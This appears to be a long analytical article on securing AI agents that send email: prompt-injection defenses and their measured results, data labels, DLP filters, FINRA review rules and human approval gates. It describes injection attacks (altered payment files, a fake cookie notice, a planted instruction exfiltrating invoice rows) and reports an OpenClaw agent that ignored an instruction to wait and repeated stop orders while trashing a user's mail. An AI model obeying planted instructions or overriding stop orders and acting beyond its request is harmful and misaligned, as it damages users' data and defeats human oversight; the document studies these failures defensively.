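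Garby and colleagues also built their own agent, Randori, which always checks labels but permits explicit exceptions. The planning model can mark a piece of outside data as trusted, but it must do so in the program, before reading any outside data, so a reviewer can see every exception. Randori completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL did with policies, and only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to make whatever payment was specified in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents.

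SEAgent reduced the success rate of AgentDojo attacks from 39.14% to zero. Ji and colleagues measured its usefulness on a different benchmark, API-Bank, where it raised two false alarms and its tool calls were correct about as often as an unprotected agent's. These results don't show how much legitimate work the email rule would block in an office where people regularly send each other personal data.

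The label checks take almost no time. In Ji and colleagues' tests with several agents, policy checks took less than 0.01 seconds on average. The extra work for models takes longer. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than simple filters and noted that its programs are longer than ordinary tool calls. FIDES needs an extra model call for each question about hidden text.

CaMeL also requires a description of each tool's output format, because the planning model writes its program before seeing any output. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends CaMeL to several agents working together, calls writing these descriptions a modest task that developers can do once, in advance.

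Tests with a fixed set of attacks can make a weak defense look strong, because real attackers adapt their attacks when they fail. Microsoft's LLMail-Inject contest, which opened in December 2024, let participants do this against a simulated email assistant. The 839 participants tried to make it send an email that its user had not requested, and they submitted more than 208,000 different attacks.

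Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, automated this persistence by having a model revise each attack six times, based only on which versions had succeeded. PIGuard, a filter that looks for planted instructions, had stopped every fixed attack on an agent running GPT-4o-mini. With adaptive attacks, 28.0% succeeded against PIGuard and 7.7% against Progent, which restricts tools and their arguments.

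CaMeL was the most effective of the ten defenses overall, but it reduced ordinary work the most for four of the five models. Rewording an attack doesn't help against a correct label, because the label depends on the text's source, not its content.

### Labels that spread

In a long session, labels become more restrictive with everything the agent reads. An assistant that opens the salary file could later be unable to write to any customer. The temporary agents that Zhang and colleagues propose limit this problem, because each one ends when its task is finished. The researchers warn that agents with long memories can bring up private data from earlier sessions.

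FIDES's yes-or-no answers offer another way around the problem, since a company could decide that such a short answer is safe to release. Costa and colleagues did not use this feature in their tests. The company would also need to limit the number of answers, because each one can halve the range of possible salaries. Seventeen answers are enough to identify any whole-dollar salary below $131,072 (2¹⁷).

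A message can reveal a secret even if it contains none of the private data. If an agent emails someone only when a customer's balance is above a certain amount, the email's arrival reveals that the balance is above that amount. CaMeL blocks the simplest cases, but Garby and colleagues found others that it misses. FIDES does not try to block such leaks. Costa and colleagues argue that blocking them would essentially mean forbidding an agent to send anything publicly visible once it had read something private.

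### Who writes the labels

Someone has to label the data and write the policies. Costa and colleagues treated an email's sender and recipients as its readers, although they note that someone may have shared it more widely. A company could also base labels on its existing file permissions. But if someone has mistakenly shared a salary file with the whole company, its label will let the agent send salaries to every employee.

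Ji and colleagues had a model label each tool and had people check the labels, but the correct label isn't always obvious. Both of SEAgent's false alarms occurred when an agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labeling Wikipedia as trusted, which would prevent these alarms. But anyone can edit Wikipedia, so that label would also give strangers a way to influence the agent.

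SEAgent can be set to ask the user instead of blocking a call, but the user can then permanently allow the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues add that hand-written policies soon become inadequate because agents change their plans as they learn more.

Vague requests make it harder to write a good policy. "Deal with my inbox" gives the host much less to check than "email the March total to the accountant". Ma and colleagues compared fully specified tasks with tasks that left the choice of action to outside text, such as a request to do everything on an online to-do list. Fixed attacks on an unprotected agent running GPT-4o-mini succeeded 43.3% of the time on the fully specified tasks and 87.5% of the time on the open-ended ones. A system that tracks labels can block most actions that come from the to-do list, but it may then leave much of the list undone.

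### Agents that work by clicking

Data labels work best when each tool has a clear purpose. A call to an email tool includes the recipients and the text. An agent that operates a computer through its screen clicks at certain coordinates, and the same click could send an email, delete a file or close a window. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) therefore adapts CaMeL to such agents without its data policies.

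The system keeps planning separate from reading. The planning model writes a program with branches for whatever might appear on the screen, and a separate model picks the branch that matches what is there. These programs contained about 41 tool calls on average, compared with five in AgentDojo. On OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks, the system retained up to 57% of the performance of leading models.

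An attacker can't add a new step to such a program but may be able to influence which branch it takes. In one of Foerster and colleagues' tests, a fake cookie notice in an advertisement led the agent to another website. The researchers tried cross-checking the screen with the page's code and with a second model, but they expect any defense of this kind to work only some of the time.

For agents that work in a browser, the host can check web requests instead of clicks. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a research system that does this. Whichever button the agent clicks, submitting a form produces a request that contains the data and its destination. Website developers have to supply information about what their sites' requests do. This approach doesn't cover desktop programs, where Foerster and colleagues find no equivalent place to check.

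### True labels on false messages

A message can be false even when its recipient is cleared to read it. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an instruction in one email could make a summary of several emails come out empty, even though the summary would go to the right person and reveal no secrets. In Ji and colleagues' test of CaMeL, a homeowner asked an agent to give a relative access to the house, using an ID from a recent message. An attacker had changed the ID, so the agent gave the wrong person access even though it carried out the correct steps.

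The same thing could happen with the office manager's invoices. Suppose an email in a supplier's name gives a new bank account number, and the agent passes it on to the accountant. The accountant is allowed to see it, so the rule about readers permits the message. A stricter policy could require every detail in the message to come from a trusted source, but then the agent couldn't pass on anything a supplier wrote, including genuine invoice amounts.

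FIDES can require that the decision to send a message and the choice of recipient come from trusted sources, while allowing the text to draw on untrusted ones. The host could add a line to the email saying that the account number came from an unverified outside message. The accountant would still have to call the supplier, on a number already on file, to check whether the account is real.

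## What companies learned from checking employees' outgoing messages

A company can't label what its employees have read and remember, the way a host can label everything an agent reads, so companies inspect employees' finished emails before they leave. Data loss prevention (DLP) software warns about, holds or blocks messages and files that seem to contain protected data. It can inspect an agent's messages in the same way, but some of its methods depend on the sender being a person.

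### How a filter examines an email

Suppose the office manager means to email the company's salary file to the payroll clerk but addresses it to the accountant. A DLP filter can detect this mistake in several ways.

The simplest filter searches for text formatted like protected data, such as the 16 digits of a typical payment card number. Plenty of other numbers have 16 digits, so the filter also applies a checksum, a calculation that every genuine card number satisfies. Starting from the right, it doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9 and adds everything up. The total must be a multiple of 10. In 4111 1111 1111 1111, a number that programmers use for testing, the doubled digits add up to 22 and the others to 8, so the total is 30 and the number passes.

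A random 16-digit number has a one in ten chance of passing the check-digit test for card numbers. In an email listing 1,000 16-digit order numbers, a filter would therefore mistake about 100 for card numbers, unless it also looked for nearby words such as "Visa" or "expires". Filters depend even more on the surrounding words to detect US Social Security numbers, which have no check digit, and salaries, since a figure like $61,000 could refer to anything.

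For the salary file, a fingerprint works better. The company gives the file to the DLP software, which turns every run of, say, five words into a short code and stores the codes. The filter computes codes for each outgoing message in the same way and counts the matches. It can recognize a copied paragraph even if the manager has renamed the file or pasted the text into the email. Some products also fingerprint single records, so that an employee's name and exact salary in one message count as a match even when other words separate them.

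A sensitivity label is a mark, such as "Confidential", that a person or program attaches to a file or email. A filter that uses these labels only has to check whether the recipient is allowed to receive items with that label. It makes few mistakes when the labels are right, but it lets through any file that nobody labeled.

The filter may also use a classifier, a model that has learned from examples, such as contracts or medical letters, to score how closely a new text resembles them. A classifier can recognize a discussion of salaries that shares no wording with the salary file. The company sets the score at which the filter reacts. A lower threshold catches more protected text but also more harmless text.

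The company also decides what the filter does when it finds a match. The filter can warn the manager but still let them send the message, or it can require them to type a reason first and record it. It can also hold the message until somebody else has looked at it, or block it. A company might choose a warning for a single card number and a block for a file with thousands.

### How often email goes to the wrong person

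These methods would not help if the manager sent the March invoice total to the wrong accountant, because the total isn't protected data. Yet sending information to the wrong address is among the most common mistakes that organizations report to regulators.

In 2023, organizations told the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), about 1,744 cases of data emailed to the wrong person. According to Beyond Encryption, a security vendor that compiled the figures, this was 16% of all reported incidents, ahead of unauthorized access (1,267), ransomware (1,230) and phishing (932). Osterman Research's *Misdirected communications* (2025) reports that the share was 21% in the last quarter of 2024, again the highest of any type. Osterman Research blames hurried office work and address autocomplete, which makes it easy to pick the wrong name.

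The pattern is the same in Guernsey, a much smaller jurisdiction. Organizations there reported 61 breaches in the last quarter of 2025, and misdirected email was the most common type, according to *Improved breach reporting by employees in final quarter of 2025*, a summary from the island's data protection authority (ODPA). Of all 61 breaches, the authority classed only 12 as high-risk. Misdirected email remained the most common type in the first quarter of 2026.

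GRC Solutions' *A deep dive into the ICO's numbers* notes that such data covers only the breaches organizations reported, so the true number is probably higher. Misdirected email's share of the total may be inflated, though, because wrong recipients often write back, which makes these breaches easier to notice than a stolen copy of a database.

Verizon's annual reports on data breaches give a lower figure for a wider category. "Miscellaneous errors", which include sending data to the wrong person, made up 25% of breaches in the 2024 edition, 12% in 2025 and 8% in the *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026). The decline doesn't show that employees became more careful, because the share of system intrusions rose from 36% to 61% over the same editions, which would lower the share of errors even if their number stayed the same. Errors remain a persistent problem in healthcare, and Becker's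 Hospital Review's *Staff mistakes plague healthcare cybersecurity*, which draws on Verizon's data, lists misdelivery first among the sector's most common errors.

An agent can confuse two people with the same first name, even though it doesn't pick names from a drop-down list in a hurry, and it knows less about them than an employee who has met both. An allowlist with one address prevents this mistake. If the agent needs a longer list, a filter would have to judge which of the permitted people the message is for.

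### Predicting the wrong recipient

Carvalho and Cohen (2007), in *Preventing Information Leaks in Email*, presented what they called the first attempt to solve that problem. They treated it as outlier detection, looking for the recipient who fits the message worst. Suppose the manager writes about overtime pay to the payroll clerk, the personnel officer and, by mistake, a journalist with the same first name as the company's director. Software could pick out the journalist by comparing the text with earlier emails to each recipient, and by checking whether the three have ever received a message together.

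Gmail's "Got the wrong Bob?" feature used a similar idea, comparing a message's recipients with the groups the user usually wrote to. It worked only on group emails, so it couldn't have helped with an invoice total sent to one person.

Zilberman, Shabtai and Rokach (2010) considered none of the methods of the time satisfactory. The filters missed many mistakes and often flagged correct recipients. Products have since adopted machine learning. Proofpoint, a security company, markets a filter that learns each user's habits and flags an unusual recipient, inside or outside the company, even when the message contains no recognizable protected data.

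Methods based on past habits work poorly for some agents. A new agent has no history, and every new prospect a sales agent emails is an outlier. But an agent has an explicit task, so the host can check the recipient against the task instead. When the request is as clear as "email the accountant", this is likely to work better than any prediction from past mail.

### Why most alerts are false

Even a good filter raises mostly false alerts when harmful messages are rare. Suppose a company sends 10,000 messages, 10 of them harmful, and its filter catches 90% of the harmful ones but wrongly flags 2% of the rest. The filter would flag 9 harmful messages and about 200 harmless ones. This example uses assumed numbers because regulators count breaches but not harmless messages.

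- The filter catches 10 × 0.90 = 9 harmful messages.
- It also flags 9,990 × 0.02 ≈ 200 harmless ones.
- Of about 209 alerts, 9 are real, or 4%.

In general, if p is the share of messages that are harmful, c the share of those that the filter catches, and f the share of harmless messages that it flags, then

share of alerts that are real = pc / (pc + (1 − p)f)

If a reviewer spends two minutes on each alert, the company pays for seven hours of work to find nine bad messages. That may be worth it if one of the nine contains the salary file. The filter's accuracy is a poor guide to its value, because software that never raised an alert would classify 99.9% of these messages correctly.

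Changing one assumption at a time gives very different results:

| Change | Alerts | Real alerts | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 209 | 9 | 4% |
| The filter catches every harmful message | 210 | 10 | 5% |
| The filter flags 0.1% of harmless messages instead of 2% | 19 | 9 | 47% |
| The filter examines only 500 riskier messages, 8 of them harmful | 17 | 7 | 42% |
| An allowlist has already stopped 8 of the 10 harmful messages | 202 | 2 | 1% |

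The share of alerts that are real rises a great deal when the filter flags fewer harmless messages, or when it examines only the messages most likely to cause trouble, such as those with attachments for outsiders. Catching more of the harmful messages hardly changes that share. The narrower search misses two harmful messages because the filter never examines them.

The case with the allowlist matters most for least privilege. The company is much safer because only two harmful messages reach the filter, but the reviewer's job gets worse, with about a hundred false alerts for every real one. Narrow permissions and content filters work together, but the better the permissions are, the less sense it makes to have a person read every alert.

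When a filter warns senders, they do this work themselves. Under the original assumptions, employees would see about 22 false warnings for every real one, and many would learn to click past them. If employees dismiss half of the real warnings, a filter that flags 90% of harmful messages prevents only 45% of them.

### Supervised messages at brokerage firms

US brokerage firms check messages under detailed rules from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a self-regulatory organization that oversees them. The rules depend partly on how many people a message reaches. FINRA's *2210. Communications with the Public* defines a written message that goes to more than 25 retail investors within 30 days as a "retail communication". A principal, a supervisor with the right registration, must approve it before the firm uses it. A message to 25 or fewer is "correspondence", which the firm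 may review after sending it.

Firms don't need advance approval for posts in interactive online forums, or for messages that neither recommend an investment nor promote a product or service.

FINRA's *3110. Supervision* lets firms decide, based on risk, how much correspondence to read before it goes out. A firm that doesn't read all of it in advance must train employees in its correspondence procedures and keep checking that they follow them. It also needs a way to identify messages that contain customers' complaints or instructions, or that concern their money or securities.

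Firms may use a list of words to search for suspicious messages, but each supervisor "is responsible for any deficiency in the system's criteria", according to FINRA guidance quoted in Bond Case Briefs' *SEC OKs FINRA's New Supervisory Rules* (2014). If the list omits "guaranteed" and the search misses a message promising a customer a guaranteed profit, the supervisor is responsible for that omission.

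The firm must record who reviewed a message, when, and how it handled any significant problem the reviewer found. Under the rule, "merely opening a communication is not sufficient review". Supervisors may delegate the reading but remain responsible for it. They generally may not supervise their own work or people who control their pay. A company could apply the same principle to agents by never letting the model that wrote a message be its only reviewer.

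FINRA also adjusts its scrutiny to a firm's record. For their first year, new firms must submit material for websites and other public media to FINRA at least 10 business days before using it. If an established firm breaks the content standards, FINRA can impose a similar requirement on everything the firm writes. A firm doesn't have to resubmit a template if only the statistics in it have changed.

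These practices would suit agents. A new agent could start under close review, move to lighter review after a good record, and return to close review after a mistake. Once a reminder had been approved, the agent could send it again with a new date without fresh approval. But a company can replace the model behind an agent overnight. The agent's good record would then be partly the work of a model it no longer uses, so a new model should probably start under close review again.

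Messages approved in advance can still break the rules. Firms must submit fund advertisements to FINRA before using them if they contain performance rankings or comparisons that the firm created itself. From 2023 to 2025, 176 of 1,315 such submissions (13%) broke the rules, according to FINRA's *Regulatory Notice 26-14* (2026). A principal must approve any material before the firm submits it, so a qualified person should already have approved all 176. FINRA considers 13% relatively low. Some of the faults may have been minor, and these advertisements are more complicated than most email.

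The same filter is far more useful to a company when it checks one kind of message that is often faulty than when it checks every message. At this 13% fault rate, a filter that catches 90% of faulty messages and flags 2% of the rest would be right in 87% of its alerts, compared with 4% in the office example.

### What FINRA asks of AI agents

In July 2026, the same notice proposed ending the requirement that a principal approve every retail communication in advance. Each firm would instead write procedures for deciding which kinds need approval, based on factors such as how complex the product is, whether the message recommends it, how the firm distributes the message, and whether reviews have found problems before. The content standards would not change, and firms would need training and follow-up checks wherever they gave up advance review.

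AI is one reason for the proposal. FINRA explains that the approval requirement is hard to apply to AI-written messages because the right standard depends on how widely a message is sent and what it promotes, and the speed and volume of these messages make this harder. At Nylas's suggested cap of 50 messages an hour, an agent could pass 25 recipients in about half an hour. If it also varied the sales pitch slightly for each person, the firm would have to decide whether it had sent one retail communication or dozens of separate letters.

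The proposal would also make it easier for firms to use AI to review messages, if they vet, test and monitor it. The old rule still applies. FINRA was reviewing comments in October and planned to send the change in the second quarter of 2027 to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which has to approve it.

FINRA has no separate rulebook for agents. Its FAQ holds firms responsible for their communications whether a person or an AI wrote them. A chatbot's messages can count as correspondence or as retail communications, depending on the type and number of recipients. FINRA's *GenAI*, guidance from December 2025, warns that agents may exceed the authority the user intended or disclose sensitive data. It suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access, where to involve a person, and how to track and restrict the agent's actions. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, FINRA executive Greg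 Ruppert later surveyed the kinds of agents that firms were trying out and stressed that the survey created no new requirements.

Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, writes that FINRA's oversight report for 2027, published in December 2026, recommends narrow system access for agents, detailed activity logs and clear authority to shut an agent down. It also recommends keeping agents out of systems for trading, making payments or changing accounts. A quarter of FINRA's member firms now report using generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier.

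These are suggestions, and FINRA is still drafting guidance on how its rules apply to AI tools. Keeping an agent away from the trading system is sensible, but the agent could still email a customer a promise that the firm can't keep. For an agent that writes to customers, the older rules on who reviews which messages are more relevant than the new list.

### What carries over to agents

A warning helps an employee by reminding them of something they already know. A manager who sees "this recipient is outside your company" realizes that the email should have gone to someone else. Ruppert notes that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees, and a warning can't supply it. A good model may respond by checking the address again, which is useful. But it may also decide that the task requires the message and send it anyway, since a warning doesn't block sending.

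Requiring a typed reason is also much less useful when the sender is a model. An employee who has to explain why the salary file should go to an outsider may reconsider while typing, but a model can produce a plausible reason for almost any message in a second. The reason is still worth recording, but the host should store it next to facts the model can't alter, such as the task, the recipient and the files the agent opened.

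One clear advantage of agents is that the host can make every block final, which few companies would dare to do with their employees' email. Under the earlier assumptions, this raises the share of harmful messages that the filter stops from 45% to 90%. It also stops all 200 harmless messages that the filter wrongly flags, most of which employees would have sent anyway. The company therefore needs a way to handle those messages, most obviously by holding them for a person to review, although approvers review poorly when they are tired.

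Returning a blocked message to the model for rewording is worse, because it gives a harmful message more chances to pass the filter. If each new version has an independent 10% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of three versions passes is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. The host should hold the message after the first refusal and leave the next step to someone else.

Fingerprinting loses the most effectiveness when agents write the messages instead of employees, because employees tend to paste text or attach files, while agents summarize. If the salary file contains the sentence "Ana Ruiz will earn 61,000 dollars from the first of May", the software stores a code for each of its seven runs of five consecutive words. An agent with no intention of hiding the source might write "Ana Ruiz's pay goes up to $61,000 in May", which contains none of those runs.

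| Method | An employee pastes a paragraph from the salary file | An agent summarizes the paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern and checksum | No match, because salaries have no special form | No match |
| Fingerprint of the text | Match | Usually no match |
| Fingerprint of a record (name and salary) | Match | Match if the exact name and figure remain |
| Sensitivity label | Often no match, because the label stays with the file | No match, unless the host carries the label over |
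| Trained classifier | Probable match | Probable match |

For agents, a company should therefore rely more on record fingerprints and classifiers, and ideally on data labels that follow information through the agent's work. A record fingerprint would miss, for example, a salary that the agent has rounded to "about sixty thousand".

Reviewing false alerts takes more time as the number of messages grows. If agents increase the company's output from 10,000 messages to 100,000 and nothing else changes, the filter produces about 2,090 alerts, and the reviewer needs 70 hours instead of seven. Giving agents narrower tasks can offset some of this growth. An agent that only sends appointment reminders has no reason to mention a salary or a card number, so the filter can block messages containing either with little risk of stopping a legitimate one.

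An email filter also misses whatever an agent types into a web form. Companies already have this problem with employees who paste text into chatbots. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that employees' use of unapproved AI tools has tripled to 45% and is increasing data leakage.

### The Copilot fault of 2026

DLP products have begun to control what AI assistants may read, as well as what people send. In Microsoft 365, a company can set a DLP rule that keeps emails and files with certain sensitivity labels out of Copilot's answers. This is closer to least privilege than checking outgoing mail, because the assistant never receives the restricted content and so can't repeat it.

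In January 2026, Copilot Chat summarized emails marked confidential even though companies had set data loss prevention (DLP) rules to prevent it. Microsoft traced the problem to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up items from the Sent Items and Drafts folders despite their labels, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026). Other folders didn't appear to be affected. Customers first reported the fault on January 21, and Microsoft's advisory is dated February 3.

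The direct harm was probably limited. The two folders hold a user's own sent mail and drafts, so the person who read a summary could usually have opened the original. The published accounts describe summaries inside Copilot, not confidential text that reached outsiders. But assistants use drafts and sent mail to prepare replies. If an agent with a sending tool had the same fault, it could include a confidential draft in an email to a customer.

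A second filter on outgoing mail might not catch that email, because the summary would carry no label unless the host had added one, and it would share little wording with the draft. Both checks can depend on the same label, so they may not be independent. A recipient allowlist doesn't depend on labels, so it would still limit who could receive the summary.

Labels can also leave gaps when the software works as Microsoft intended. According to Microsoft's documentation, as quoted in Briefly's *Copilot Chat bug bypasses DLP on 'Confidential' email*, excluding labeled content from Copilot in certain Office apps still leaves it available elsewhere, such as in Teams and Copilot Chat. An administrator who tests the setting only in Word could easily assume it applies everywhere.

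Companies can look for such gaps themselves. An administrator could put a labeled dummy email in every folder, including Drafts and Sent Items, and ask the assistant about it in each app. Repeating the test after every update would take a few minutes and could reveal a fault like this one before an employee came across it.

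## Approval before sending

When a sending policy or a DLP filter holds a message, the message waits at an approval gate until the agent's user, a colleague or a second program decides whether to release it. Supervisors at brokerage firms already approve advertisements this way. But an agent can produce hundreds of drafts a day, nearly all harmless, and few people can read that many without becoming less careful.

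### From draft to release

Suppose the office manager wants to approve the invoice email before it goes out. The errand runs normally until the model calls the sending tool. The host then takes over:

1. The host stores the whole message and computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character.
2. It shows the manager the recipients, the full text, the attachments and the reason for the message.
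3. The manager approves, edits or rejects the draft. An edited draft gets a new hash.
4. The host checks the hash, sends the stored copy and cancels the approval so that nobody can use it twice.

*Human-in-the-Loop Approvals* (Holloran, 2026) notes that agent toolkits let a developer add a pause for approval with a one-line setting. The protection this gives depends on the approval screen, the policy behind it and what happens when the agent resumes. If a manager approves "the email to the accountant" and the model then writes it again, the accountant may receive text that nobody has read. Approvals should also expire, because figures in a message may be out of date by the time it is sent.

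Holloran recommends showing the reviewer the tool's actual arguments rather than the model's description of them. A model that has picked the wrong accountant will still describe its message as "the March total, to the accountant", so the screen should show full addresses as well as names and flag any recipient the agent has never written to. To show why the message is being sent, the host can quote the manager's original request and keep the agent's own explanation separate.

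Sometimes a reviewer can't spot the problem even from the complete message. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an outside auditor summary totals only. A planted instruction then leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv, and the agent asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

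Hossain and colleagues tested four approval screens on 80 volunteers, who each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The original request and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
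| The same facts, with the relevant steps linked and their combined effect stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more information. The further gain from linking the steps may be due to chance, since the 95% interval for that difference includes zero. For the invoice email, it would be useful to add the manager's request and a list of the files the agent used. People in the experiment took roughly twice as long when they had this kind of information.

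### An instruction to wait is not a gate

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an OpenClaw agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to". The same routine had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but on her real inbox the agent began deleting mail without asking.

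Yue saw this on her phone. Willison (2026) describes a screenshot in which she asks the agent at 6:00 PM what it is doing, then orders it to stop in three messages, the last at 6:03. The agent kept issuing commands to put old mail in the trash. Yue ran to the Mac mini that hosted it and shut down its processes. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* and OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) report that the agent deleted hundreds of emails, but AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete them.

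Yue blamed compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the software condenses the earlier part. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger this, and the condensed version left out her instruction to wait. This would explain the weeks of success, since the test inbox was probably too small to cause compaction. An instruction to "be proactive" may also have contributed. Yue had earlier deleted every such instruction she could find in the agent's files, but said she might have missed one.

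She called it a "rookie mistake", but it is easy to make, because an instruction to wait looks the same as an enforced approval step while the agent follows it. The agent needed only to read mail to make suggestions, yet it had permission to delete mail throughout. With a read-only scope, the mail service would have refused every deletion even after the agent lost the instruction. Afterwards the agent apologized and saved a "hard rule" to its memory that it must get explicit approval before acting. That rule may survive the next compaction, but it still works only if the model follows it.

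To enforce an instruction such as "Show me every email before you send it", the host has to withhold the agent's permission to send. It can grant a scope that covers only drafts, if the mail service offers one, or keep the credential itself and use it only after an approval. An agent that loses the instruction can then still write drafts, but it can't send them. Yue had some chance of recovering her mail from the trash, but if the agent had been sending replies, she could not have recalled them.

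### How carefully people approve

Software can hold a message until someone approves it, but it can't ensure that the approver reads it. Much of the evidence on how people handle approval requests comes from coding agents, which routinely ask for permission before running commands.

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* (Anthropic, March 2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accepted 93% of its permission prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026). These rates alone don't prove that users were careless, because most commands are safe and a careful reviewer would approve them too.

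Anthropic also ran an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behavior it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic used these results to justify replacing the prompts. The testers had none of their own work at stake, and they were reading commands, which are harder to understand than email. A manager reviewing messages in plain English would probably do better, at least when the fault is visible in the text.

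People did better in experiments with office tasks. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to approve every action took about eight seconds on each and blocked 59.6% of the unrequested ones.

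| Experiment | Share of requests that were bad | Share of bad requests people stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 50% | 45% |
| Hossain and colleagues, linked steps | 50% | 76% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 39% | 60% |
| Anthropic, dangerous command | One prompt per session | 14% |

These experiments differ too much to compare strictly. Still, someone who finds a problem in every second or third request has good reason to keep looking, while an office approver might go weeks without finding one. Approvers of routine email may well do worse than the volunteers.

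*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in ordinary work. It followed 400 programmers who repeatedly reviewed AI-written code in public projects over seven months. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half, and they wrote 22% fewer comments in the latest tenth than in the earliest. The code may have improved over that time, in which case approving more of it would be reasonable. But Yu and colleagues think the drop in comments fits habituation better, and approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period.

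Approvers may not notice how much they miss. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people overseeing coding agents ran tests and inspected results, but failed to produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied widely. A manager who reads an invoice email closely but never opens the invoices could miss an error in much the same way.

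Some people stop requiring approval altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31, the prompts gave too little information for the user to judge the action.

Hossain and colleagues cite studies from 2010 to 2013 in which people accepted consent dialogs that looked like familiar boilerplate and few users paid attention to permission screens, although the design of a warning made a large difference. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reported that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. Many of those overrides were probably right, because the alert didn't matter for the patient in question, but repeatedly dismissing irrelevant alerts also teaches clinicians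 to dismiss ones that matter.

### Choosing which messages wait

A company can save an approver's attention by letting most messages through. It then has to choose which ones to hold.

| What waits | What the approver can catch | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Every message | Any fault visible on the screen | Attention falls as the queue grows |
| Messages to new or outside recipients | Wrong addresses and unwanted first emails | Later messages to the same person go out unread |
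| Messages with high-risk content | Salaries, attachments, promises of money | The filter misses risks that nobody described to it |
| Every message, briefly, with a right to cancel | Faults that someone notices in time | Silence counts as approval |

A rule that requires approval for new recipients can hold different messages from one that requires it for outside recipients. Shane Mac's finance agent posted his bank balance to his own colleagues. An outside-recipient rule would have let the post through, but a new-recipient rule would have held it if the agent had never posted in that channel before. For an office agent, the new-recipient rule is probably better, along with a content rule for whatever the company would most regret sending. Sebastian Heyneman's agent had been negotiating with the same businessman for some time when it promised 24,000 francs, so only a content rule could have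 held that message.

People also seem to take more care over a plan than over its individual steps. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval but only 3% of individual permission requests, though plans may simply contain more to disagree with. Even so, a salesperson can spend ten minutes reviewing a list of prospects, a template and a daily cap, and approve them all at once, rather than spend a few seconds approving each of 500 messages.

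*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares several ways to reduce approval prompts. Letting an agent work freely inside a sandbox reduced Claude Code's prompts by 84%, but this does little for email, since a message has to leave the sandbox to be useful. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests distinguishing between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. An approver could then reject a single draft or tell the host never to write to that customer again.

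Users may not be the best people to set these rules. Another group in Yan's experiment chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for four kinds of action, including sending or publishing information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. When the agent then asked about unrequested actions, they approved 67%, compared with 40% among people who had to review every action individually. For example, 15 of 31 approved a public post announcing that the user was traveling, compared with 7 of 34 in the other group. Yan recruited some of the rule-setting group later, so the groups may have differed from the start. A company could still respond to these results by setting "never" for anything an agent doesn't need to send.

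With delayed sending, the host queues the message, tells the owner, and sends it after perhaps 15 minutes unless the owner cancels, whereas a gate holds it until the owner approves. This suits reminders and confirmations, where lateness does more harm than a small mistake. The queue also lets the owner see 30 near-identical emails to strangers together, when each might have looked harmless alone.

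The delay protects only while someone is watching and can cancel a message. Heyneman was asleep, so every 15-minute window would have run out. The host could count only working hours toward the window, but the night's messages would then wait until morning. The cancel button must also remove the message from the host's queue directly, without relying on the agent, because Yue's agent carried on despite Yue's orders to stop.

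Delaying outgoing messages suits how experienced users supervise agents. Anthropic's February study found that new Claude Code users let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. Interrupting is a reasonable way to supervise an agent while it writes code, but a user can't stop an email after the agent sends it unless the host delays delivery.

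### Four hundred drafts a day

Suppose a company's agents write 400 drafts a day, two of them harmful. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each draft needs 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, to read them all. If the reviewer gets tired and catches half of the harmful drafts, the review stops one a day.

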